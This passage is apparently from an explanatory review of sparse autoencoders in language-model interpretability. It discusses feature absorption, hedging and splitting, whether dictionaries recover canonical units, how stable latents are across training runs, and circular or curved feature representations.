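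Let w₁ be the direction of the broad feature, or parent, and w₂ the direction of the narrow one, or child. Both have length one and they are at right angles. The child is active only when the parent is. A text therefore produces one of three vectors: 0 when neither is active, w₁ when only the parent is, and w₁ + w₂ when both are. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries with two latents, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

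e₁ = w₁ − δw₂, e₂ = w₂, d₁ = w₁, d₂ = w₂ + δw₁

When δ is 0, each latent matches one feature. As δ grows, the child's latent takes on more of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent becomes less active whenever the child is present.

If only the parent is active, the activities are 1 and 0 and the decoder returns w₁. If both are active, they are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁, which is w₁ + w₂. The reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is. The total activity is 1 in the first case and 2 − δ in the second, so the expected penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is

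P(parent only) + (2 − δ) × P(both)

Suppose the parent occurs alone in 20 percent of texts and with the child in 10 percent. With no absorption, the expected penalty is 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. With full absorption, it is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

Part of this saving comes from the loophole described earlier, because d₂ has length √2 at full absorption. If we hold its length at one, the child's latent needs an activity of about 1.41 to make the same contribution to the reconstruction, and the expected penalty is about 0.34, which is still below 0.4.

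| Text | Probability | Activity without absorption | Activity with full absorption | Full absorption, directions of length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

As Shi and colleagues point out, the derivation compares only the dictionaries in one family, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary would show absorption. But absorption does appear in training. Chanin and colleagues made artificial data from four features and trained an autoencoder with four latents on it. When the features occurred independently, the latents matched them perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent was active only when the parent occurred without the child.

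Nesting doesn't have to be strict. In another run, where the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time, the parent's latent activity was 0.67 when both were present and 1 when the parent was alone.

### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using a task with known answers. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction that best separates words starting with a given letter from other words.

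In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the model's third layer, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often the latent is right when it is active with how many of the S words it is active on, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. The latent was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responded to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, was active instead.

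Latent 1085 pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 typically was on other words, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the model's activations.

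The researchers then tested whether the model relied on it. They turned off one latent at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter exceeded its average score for the other letters. According to Shi and colleagues, turning off latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, and no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, turning off what remained had no significant effect. The model was using the fact that "short" starts with S, and in this dictionary that fact was part of the latent for "short".

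Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, with average rates of up to about 0.35. The exact figure deserves little weight because Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and think their method misses many cases, and Shi and colleagues note that its false-positive rate has not been estimated. The test covers only spelling, and it stops working after layer 17 because by then the model has moved the information to a different token.

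Not every split in this experiment was misleading. Another dictionary had one latent for words starting with a capital L and a second for words starting with a lowercase l. Together they covered the concept, and it was easy to see what each one did. Absorption is worse because the broad latent still appears to cover the whole concept, and the texts that activate it most strongly don't show the exceptions.

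Absorption weakens the Clouseau test because an inactive latent doesn't show that the information was absent. If the latent for the discontinued train was active and the one for the closed hotel was not, the model may still have relied on both facts. The hotel's closure could have been part of a narrower latent, perhaps one for what the butler said about that hotel, just as "starts with S" was part of the latent for "short".

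### Small dictionaries blur concepts together

A smaller dictionary has no latents to spare for combinations and exceptions, but it introduces a different error. When there are fewer latents than features, a latent that should track one feature also picks up part of another that tends to occur with it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

We can see why by giving a dictionary a single latent for the parent and child above. Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same direction, of length one, and there is no sparsity penalty. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it rebuilds the parent perfectly and misses the child. The error is 1 in the 10 percent of texts that contain the child, for an average of 0.1. Tilting the latent 22.5 degrees toward the child lowers the average error to about 0.06, even though the latent no longer matches either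 feature.

This error comes from the reconstruction term, so strengthening the sparsity penalty does little to prevent it when one feature implies the other. The error can also occur without nesting. In artificial data where two features tended not to occur together, the latent for the first included a negative amount of the second. When the two features were independent, the latent was correct.

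To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it. They also trained a copy without the additions on the same text. If the old latents had contained parts of concepts that now had their own latents, the old directions should shift as those parts moved out. They shifted more than chance would explain at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents. The effect shrank as width increased, and was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer.

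Hedging is worse in small dictionaries and absorption is worse in large ones, and every width in these experiments had at least one of the two problems. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside a large one to prevent absorption, but the nesting increases hedging.

### A thousand random latents against two good ones

In the examples so far, a larger dictionary separates texts that differ in some meaningful way. But *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) shows that the loss can favor splitting even when there is no finer distinction to draw.

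One experiment used artificial data in a space of 100 dimensions. Each data point was one of two opposite points, chosen at random and each at a distance of 2 from the center, plus random noise in every dimension. The data therefore form two round clouds, a mixture of two Gaussian distributions. Apart from the noise, data points differ only in which cloud they belong to, so the ideal dictionary has two latents, one pointing toward the middle of each cloud. An autoencoder with only two latents learns roughly this dictionary when λ is between about 1 and 3.

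They then built an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents, using 1,000 random points from the same mixture as both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. They tuned only the overall scale. This dictionary had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every λ up to about 7. Above that value the comparison means little, because the two good latents are active on less than 2 percent of the data. The researchers estimated the loss for an unlimited amount of data, so more data would not change the result. Large autoencoders that they trained on the mixture also used many latents.

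The splitting in this example depends heavily on the noise, which adds 100 on average to the squared length of each data point, while the choice of cloud adds only 4. A thousand latents pointing in all directions can rebuild some of that noise, while two pointing in opposite directions can rebuild almost none. The example proves that splitting can occur without any finer structure in the data. How much of the splitting in language models has this cause depends on how much of an activation vector is unstructured variation, which we can't learn from the example.

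There are signs of something similar in a real model. Makelov and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Ann and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a book to", which should continue with "Ann". The model represents whether the correct name came first or second. This feature has only two possible values, but the autoencoder spread it over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that these latents have different roles in the model and found none.

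The same experiments show that a concept can also fail to get a latent. In one part of the model, the autoencoders often found a latent for every name that could be the answer, but never for more than 22 of the repeated names, even with up to 8,192 latents. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the directions for the answer names, latents for the repeated names began to appear. Whether a concept gets a latent seems to depend partly on how strongly the model's activations express it compared with other concepts.

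### What an unlimited dictionary would contain

Dorrell gives these examples a common explanation by working out what must be true of any dictionary with the lowest possible loss. One result is that such a dictionary has no latent that is active only when another latent is active. A dictionary with a latent for dogs and another for labradors breaks this rule, because every labrador is a dog. Unless the two latents point in exactly the same direction, some small change to them will lower the loss.

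Splitting fixes such a dictionary by replacing the dog latent with one for each breed. Absorption keeps the dog latent but makes it inactive for labradors. Dorrell regards absorption as a case of splitting, because the remaining dog latent now means "a dog of none of the breeds that have their own latent". Either way, the latents become mutually exclusive categories.

Dorrell also asks whether splitting ever stops. If two latents with different directions are active on the same vector, a single latent pointing straight at that vector could rebuild it equally well with less total activity, just as a straight line is shorter than a detour. With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest loss therefore has at most one latent active at a time. Splitting continues until each vector has its own latent, except that vectors in the same direction from the fixed vector c can share one, and vectors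 very close to c need none.

This argument is a serious problem for the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return the model's true features. If it is right, the dictionary would return something closer to a catalog of the activation vectors in the training data, and its length would depend on how much text the researchers had collected. It would be hard to find a belief about Paris in such a catalog, because almost every sentence about the city would have a different entry.

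The rule holds surprisingly well in real dictionaries. Dorrell tested about 3,700 latents from an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and found no exceptions among about 14 million pairs. Some pairs did break the rule when Dorrell ran the same autoencoder on text unlike its training data, such as computer code or French and German Wikipedia. For example, a latent for French loanwords is rarely active on English text, but on French text it was active so often that some narrower latents were never active without it. The way of dividing up the activations that minimizes the loss therefore depends on the text as well as the size of the dictionary.

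The theory is limited because it describes an ideal dictionary and doesn't restrict the encoder to the simple formula above. O'Neill and colleagues found both broad and narrower latents in the same dictionary, although they used a different sparsity rule (keeping a fixed number of the most active latents) and their families need not be strictly nested. Training may also fall short of the ideal. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data with known features. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features, and none produced the merged latents that theory predicts. The theory is therefore a less reliable guide to what a particular autoencoder will do, though this is no reason to trust the autoencoder's latents more as evidence of the features.

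### Does a split in the dictionary mean a split in the model?

If the loss causes splitting, changing the loss should change how much splitting occurs. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the usual penalty, which treats each activation vector separately and so doesn't encourage the same latents to be active across similar texts. Adding a term that encourages this consistency reduced both problems with no loss of accuracy. The language model was the same before and after, so at least some of the splits came from how the autoencoder was trained.

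Some splits may still reflect distinctions the model makes. The best evidence is that finer latents have different effects. For example, a latent for "the" in machine learning text makes "dataset" more likely, while one for "the" in algebra makes "subgroup" more likely. But latents that each combine two of the model's features could differ in the same way. If the model has one feature for "the" and another for machine learning that makes words like "dataset" more likely, a latent that adds the two together will also make those words more likely. To show that the model makes the finer distinction, researchers would have to find an effect of the narrow latent that its parts don't have when active together.

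A broad latent in a small dictionary isn't necessarily a mistake either. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge features that usually occur together. A dictionary that merges them would then describe the model correctly, even though the things they represent are separate in the world.

In the Paris example, the larger dictionary had separate latents for quiz questions, travel plans and government news. The model might have a separate state for each, or it might have one Paris state that it uses in all three settings, plus general states for quizzes, travel and politics. In the second case, a large enough dictionary could still have three Paris latents, because training favors representing Paris and its setting with one active latent instead of two.

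## Does any dictionary recover the model's own units?

If a language model has units of its own, the right dictionary would list them, and we could look up whether the model has one state for Paris or three. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such units canonical and define them as unique (no other list is equally good), complete (the list leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). A dictionary that lacked any of these properties would be a poor guide to beliefs. Two equally good lists might contain different states for the belief about Paris, an incomplete list might omit the belief, and an entry with smaller parts would leave open whether the belief was the whole entry or one of its parts.

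### Do larger dictionaries add concepts or only divide them?

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, each twice the size of the one before, from 768 latents to 98,304. The reconstruction error fell at every step, from 2.72 to 1.14. A larger dictionary could reduce the error by adding concepts that the smaller one lacked, or by describing the same concepts more finely. To tell which, the researchers invented stitching, a procedure that copies a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. The error falls if the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and tends to rise if the smaller dictionary already had that information, because the combined dictionary then adds it twice.

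There were too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers sorted the latents by direction. They called a latent in the larger dictionary "novel" if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel, and adding them all to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10 percent. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it much above 0.3. When that latent was active, the smallest dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher.

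Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, because adding them would duplicate information. By adding the novel latents and then swapping in the reconstruction latents, the researchers gradually turned a dictionary of 768 latents into one of 1,536, and continued up to 12,288. Both kinds of step improved reconstruction on average. Larger dictionaries therefore add new concepts and also redescribe existing ones.

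The exact proportions mean little because, as Shi and colleagues point out, similarity varies continuously and the researchers had to choose a threshold. They chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B. But the conclusion that small dictionaries are incomplete doesn't depend on the exact threshold, since latents well below it clearly reduce the error.

It is less clear whether a large enough dictionary would be complete. Shi and colleagues report a curve fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variation levels off at about 19 percent as the dictionary grows. This is an extrapolation, and the unexplained variation might be noise that the model never uses. Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of completeness for a functionalist, because it doesn't account for effects. In one case they describe, an ordinary dictionary used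 593 latents for a direction that made almost no difference to the model's output after the first token, while a dictionary trained to preserve the output used two.

### Taking Einstein apart

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as a latent for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square". This suggested that latents in large dictionaries might have parts. To look for them, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the directions of another autoencoder's latents instead of activation vectors. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents of its own, called "meta-latents", and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries.

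The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent's meta-latents included sports, Ireland, and words starting with R. Those of the latent for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

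To check that such breakdowns make sense in general, the researchers showed a language model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, against 20 percent by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. So to a large extent, the latents of a large dictionary look like combinations of the latents of a small one.

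However, the meta-SAE explained only 55.47 percent of the variance in the directions. Max Planck was also a famous German physicist, so a model that can tell him from Einstein needs more than the parts they share, and the capital E may not be the only difference it uses. The unexplained variance could include a component specific to Einstein, which might itself be atomic.

Shi and colleagues point out a more basic limitation, that the meta-SAE works only on the dictionary's weights. Nobody changed the model's activations to see whether it uses "scientist" and "Germany" when it processes Einstein's name. The directions may overlap because the model represents Einstein by combining these concepts, or only because it gives related things similar directions. The meta-SAE is also trained with a sparsity objective, so its latents could be split or merged for the same reasons as any other SAE's.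 The experiment is good evidence that a large dictionary's latents aren't atomic, but it doesn't establish that the meta-latents are atomic.

### Training the same dictionary twice

A simple test of uniqueness is to train a dictionary twice on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. When Leask and colleagues did this with dictionaries of 3,072 latents, 94 percent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a similarity of at least 0.7. This looks close to a unique list, but a smaller share of latents matched in larger dictionaries of a different design.

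Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used TopK autoencoders, which keep the k most active latents on each token and set the rest to zero. They paired each latent in one run with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, first using encoder weights and then decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. In a dictionary of about 33,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42 percent were shared. In one of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared.

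Training more dictionaries reduced the share of latents that appeared in only one run, but slowly. With nine runs on Pythia 160M, the share was still about 35 percent. Many of these latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run was active on fragments inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the other dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the model distinguished those country names.

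In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied the number of active latents. They trained three runs at each setting on Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if both other runs had a latent pointing in a similar direction.

| Study | Model | Latents in dictionary | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 94% |
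| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192, with 64 active per token | 64.2% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192, with 128 active per token | 55.7% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192, with 256 active per token | 3.4% |

The studies count matches differently, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. For example, Lim and colleagues ignored the encoder weights, which makes a match easier. They also gave every run the same data in the same order, which they expect increased the number of matches.

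Most of the latents in the last row were never active, but even among those in use, only about 16 percent were stable. Part of the reason may be mathematical. The usual guarantee that a vector has only one decomposition into 256 latents requires any 512 of the directions to be linearly independent. Activation vectors in Pythia-70M have 512 entries, so at most 512 directions can be independent, which leaves no margin. The collapse may therefore have happened because 256 active latents is too many for this model, in which case it is little evidence about whether the model has units.

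The latents that do recur have similar activations as well as similar directions. At the two lower settings, Lim and colleagues found that a latent and its counterpart were active on largely the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90. They didn't test whether the two had the same effects on the model. Shi and colleagues report evidence that latents that don't recur often lie in a shared space of directions that does recur.

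Recurrence across training runs is only limited evidence that a unit is real, because any mistake that the training objective reliably rewards should recur just as canonical units should. In the example of colored shapes, every run could learn the nine combinations because they give a lower loss. The runs would then agree perfectly, even though those combinations are not the model's own units.

### Attempts to make the list stable

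Some of the disagreement comes from too little training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that closely matched the reference was 2 percent after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstructions came close to the reference much sooner, so good reconstructions don't show that the latents have settled. The paper also proves that dictionaries converge with more data under certain conditions, but these include the existence of a single best dictionary.

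Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that two runs can learn the same directions and still use different latents for the same text, because overlapping directions allow more than one decomposition. So they also measure the overlap in active latents, dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in either. A standard TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M scores 0.40, which means two runs share about 23 of the 40 latents active on a token.

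They prove that two runs must nearly agree on both directions and activities if both reconstruct the data closely, directions that are active together are nearly at right angles to each other, and concepts occur in varied enough combinations. They then bring the autoencoder closer to these conditions by letting latents have negative activity, penalizing overlap between directions that are active together, and replacing the simple encoder with one that works in five steps.

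On artificial data made from 4,096 known directions, the full version raised agreement from 0.11 to 0.997. On Pythia-160M it scored 0.375, slightly worse than the standard dictionary, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. The score was 0.53 without the new encoder and 0.63 when allowing negative activity was the only change. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real activations gets stuck before it reaches the best solution. Alternatively, Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, may not be sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions.

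Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried a simpler change, a penalty on large weights. In Pythia-70M, it raised the share of latents common to different runs from under 2 percent to about 35 percent of those still in use. But about 90 percent of the latents went out of use, and in one setting only 1,699 of 16,384 remained in use. They suspect that most of the benefit came from this shrinkage and that an ordinary dictionary of about 1,500 latents would have learned similar ones. If so, the penalty made the latents more consistent across runs by making the dictionary smaller, and small dictionaries leave concepts out.

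Another design, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each direction to be an average of data points. According to Shi and colleagues, later work traced its apparently high stability to every run starting from the same weights. With independent starts, the requirement gave no advantage.

### Different designs assume different units

Every autoencoder design builds in assumptions about what concepts are like. Suppose that on some token, a latent for Paris as the French capital has a reading of 0.5, and two latents about travel have readings of 0.8 and 0.9. In a standard autoencoder with a threshold of 0.4, all three are active. A TopK autoencoder with k set to 2 keeps only the two travel latents, so someone using the dictionary to look for occurrent beliefs would conclude that the model wasn't representing Paris as the capital there.

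Dictionaries also build in assumptions about how concepts are related. Nelson and colleagues note that standard dictionaries often contain pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder that allows negative activity can use one latent for both directions, so whether hot and cold, for example, are two units or opposite ends of one depends on the design. Shi and colleagues caution that the nesting in Matryoshka autoencoders imposes a hierarchy in advance, whether or not the model uses one.

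Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show that recovering known features can depend heavily on the autoencoder's design. They made artificial data from 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each of four designs 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they still explained about two thirds of the variance. BatchTopK, which recovered only 3 features, differs from TopK mainly in limiting the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens rather than the number on each token.

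In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, so explained variance could not be used to tell which dictionary best matched the true features.

However, TopK did badly on Nelson and colleagues' artificial data, where features could be present in negative amounts, so it isn't always the best design. Researchers can choose a design that suits artificial data because they know how they made it, but nobody knows which design suits a language model.

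### Nearly random directions pass many of the same tests

With a real model, researchers have to judge a dictionary by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether a dictionary has to learn good directions to do well on these tests. They trained restricted dictionaries on a layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one version they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder weights at theirs. In a third, they let the decoder directions move but kept their similarity to the random starting directions at 0.8 or above.

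| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance that the reconstruction explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute of something without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they first appear. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature. A turn of that size can raise its similarity to the feature from about 0 to 0.6, so the third version could learn a lot. In the other two, the parts of the dictionary that weren't fixed could still adapt to the random parts.

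Shi and colleagues add that some tests do separate trained dictionaries from restricted ones. The gap in detecting concepts was larger when the test could use five latents. On sentences like the one about Ann, Bob and the book, a dictionary with fixed random directions was markedly worse at controlling which name the model gave. In two other places that Korznikov and colleagues tried, trained and restricted dictionaries all scored about 0.5 on changing attributes, so that test didn't distinguish them.

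A convincing label for a latent, such as "Paris as the capital of France", is by itself weak evidence that the model has a state for that. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the language model BERT, in which people read the sentences that scored highest along a direction and looked for a pattern. They found one for 82 percent of random directions and 80 percent of the model's own coordinates, but for only 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Models tend to give similar sentences similar vectors, so the top sentences along almost any direction will have something in common.

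### The case for atomic units

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case that models have units of their own. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a fixed set, and that the vector determines how strongly each feature is present. They prove that if the features occur in enough combinations, with strengths that vary freely, no other dictionary of the same size describes every vector exactly with as few active latents. A larger dictionary can't reduce the number of active latents needed, and a smaller one needs at least twice as many on some texts.

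In the example of colored shapes, nine latents needed only one active at a time and six needed two. The theorem doesn't apply there because "blue" and "square" always had the same strength and no text combined blue with red. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, no single direction could rebuild every blue square. How widely the theorem applies therefore depends on how freely concepts vary in real text. Many don't vary freely, since every labrador, for example, is a dog. For such hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result, that a good dictionary recovers when each feature is active but not necessarily its exact direction.

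Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a small dictionary will contain the most common features and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. About 70 percent of the 4,096 latents in the smallest dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. This is compatible with the stitching results of Leask and colleagues, who measured how many latents in a larger dictionary were new, not how many from a smaller one survived.

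When dictionaries were trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of their latents matched. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, gave matches of at most 15 percent. These results make it less likely that the shared latents only reflect what the texts happened to contain.

Their most surprising result is that a broad latent can split in a larger dictionary and then reappear in an even larger one. In a dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent for the prefix "a" was active on at least 88 percent of the examples for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, its counterpart was active on only 24 to 39 percent of the examples for "ab", "ap" and "as", because each of these had its own latent. At 131,072 latents, a latent for "a" was active on at least 93 percent of the examples for each of the four prefixes,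 even though each prefix also had its own latent.

The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries, so they suggest that splitting may mostly result from allowing too few. This would also limit Dorrell's argument that an ideal dictionary keeps splitting until each vector has its own latent, which assumes a penalty on all activity. TopK training doesn't penalize activity within its limit on active latents, so it favors merging "blue" and "square" into one latent only when that limit is too low.

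Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the theory on the inner layers of models that write text, where most of the splitting results come from. The right allowance also depends on how many features are active at once, which nobody knows in advance. Paulo and Belrose found that larger allowances made runs agree less, as did Lim and colleagues. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that larger dictionaries only ever split concepts more finely.

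### Is the tool failing, or is there nothing to find?

No dictionary has been shown to have all three marks of canonical units. This does not show that language models lack such units, because a dictionary can miss features that exist. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 features were known to exist, and three of the four designs missed more than 90 percent of them. Shi and colleagues make the same point about absorption, which can occur with just two features at right angles. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Paulo and Belrose are more skeptical, and regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

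A method that reliably finds units when they exist but fails on a language model would be better evidence that there are no units. The results of Nelson and colleagues come closest, since the full version of their method was almost perfectly consistent on artificial data but no better than a standard dictionary on Pythia-160M. But real activations may be harder to train on, so this is only modest evidence.

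For a functionalist, it matters whether the model has units that current dictionaries miss. If it does, "the model's belief that Paris is the capital of France" could refer to one of them, or to a combination, before anyone can say which, much as Lewis's listeners understood the story about X before they knew that X was Plum. Feature splitting would then make the belief harder to find, and a better tool might solve that problem. If the model has no such units, no dictionary, however well trained, could settle whether it has one Paris state or three. The choice would have to rest on something other than a list of the model's parts.

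## Could the unit be a subspace or a curve rather than a single direction?

The dictionaries discussed so far give each latent a single direction. If a language model's units have several dimensions, no such dictionary could list them, even with perfect training.

A subspace contains every vector that can be made by adding a few directions together in different amounts. Two directions give a plane. A model might use a plane, or a curve inside one, to represent something that varies continuously, such as the time of day. Each latent would then cover one stretch of the curve, and a larger dictionary would cover the same curve with more latents, each covering a shorter stretch. On this hypothesis, the model's unit is the whole curve or the subspace around it, not any of the latents, broad or narrow.

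### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a model represents the time on a clock face as a point on a circle of radius 1. A dictionary has n latents with directions evenly spaced around the circle, and only one can be active at a time. The reconstruction error is largest for a point halfway between two neighboring directions, at an angle of π/n from each. Activating either latent at cos(π/n) gives the smallest possible error for that point, sin(π/n).

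The dictionary needs 32 latents to keep the error below 0.1 and 315 to keep it below 0.01. Two coordinates describe every point on the circle exactly, so the number of latents depends on how much error the researcher accepts and is not evidence about the model.

If two latents can be active at once, a few are enough to rebuild the circle exactly, because every point lies between two neighboring directions. But the usual sparsity penalty still favors a larger dictionary, for the same reason it favored a latent for blue squares. A latent that points directly at a point on the circle needs an activation of only 1, while two latents on either side of it need a total of more than 1.

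| Latents | Worst error with one active | Highest total activity with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 0.098 | 1.005 |
| 315 | 0.00997 | 1.00005 |

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that larger dictionaries divided it into shorter arcs. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. This could leave fewer latents for other features. In one simulation, adding latents to a single common feature kept reducing the loss, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

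The tiling stopped much sooner when the points also varied in their distance from the center, as they would if the model represented a time more strongly in some texts than in others. The autoencoders then used only about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because a latent picks out its arc with a fixed threshold, and a point far from the center but outside the arc can pass the threshold when a point inside the arc but near the center does not. Michaud and colleagues also checked dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and found few latents that pointed in nearly the same direction as another latent. They leave open how much tiling happens in real language models.

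### Circles for days and months

Any two unrelated directions define a plane, so a plane needs some further property to count as a unit. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, an example of the second. A circle is irreducible because a point's coordinate on one axis limits its coordinate on the other to two values, and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

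"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looks for irreducible features by grouping latents with similar directions and rebuilding activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility.

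A circle in the activations might have no effect on the model's behavior. GPT-2 small has a circle for the days of the week but answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is" correctly. Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered 31 and 29 of them correctly. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 out of 144 correctly.

Engels and colleagues intervened on these two models by changing a vector's position on the circle from one day to another and replacing the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this moved the output toward the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. When they tried positions all over the plane in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

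In Mistral, phrases about the very end of Monday were shifted along the circle of weekdays toward Tuesday, and phrases about its very beginning were shifted toward Sunday. This is good evidence that the model uses the circle to represent time as continuous, and not just as seven separate points. It is weaker evidence about features in general, since Engels and colleagues found few other examples they could interpret and don't know why.

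### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) stud, ies how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters are in the line so far, although its input tokens aren't labeled with their lengths. The researchers found ten latents for this count, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters.

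They then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. The ten latents closely reconstructed the curve by combining the two or three latents nearest to each point. A curve is a sensible compromise, because spacing 150 counts far enough apart on a straight line would require some very long vectors, and giving each count its own direction would take up 150 dimensions.

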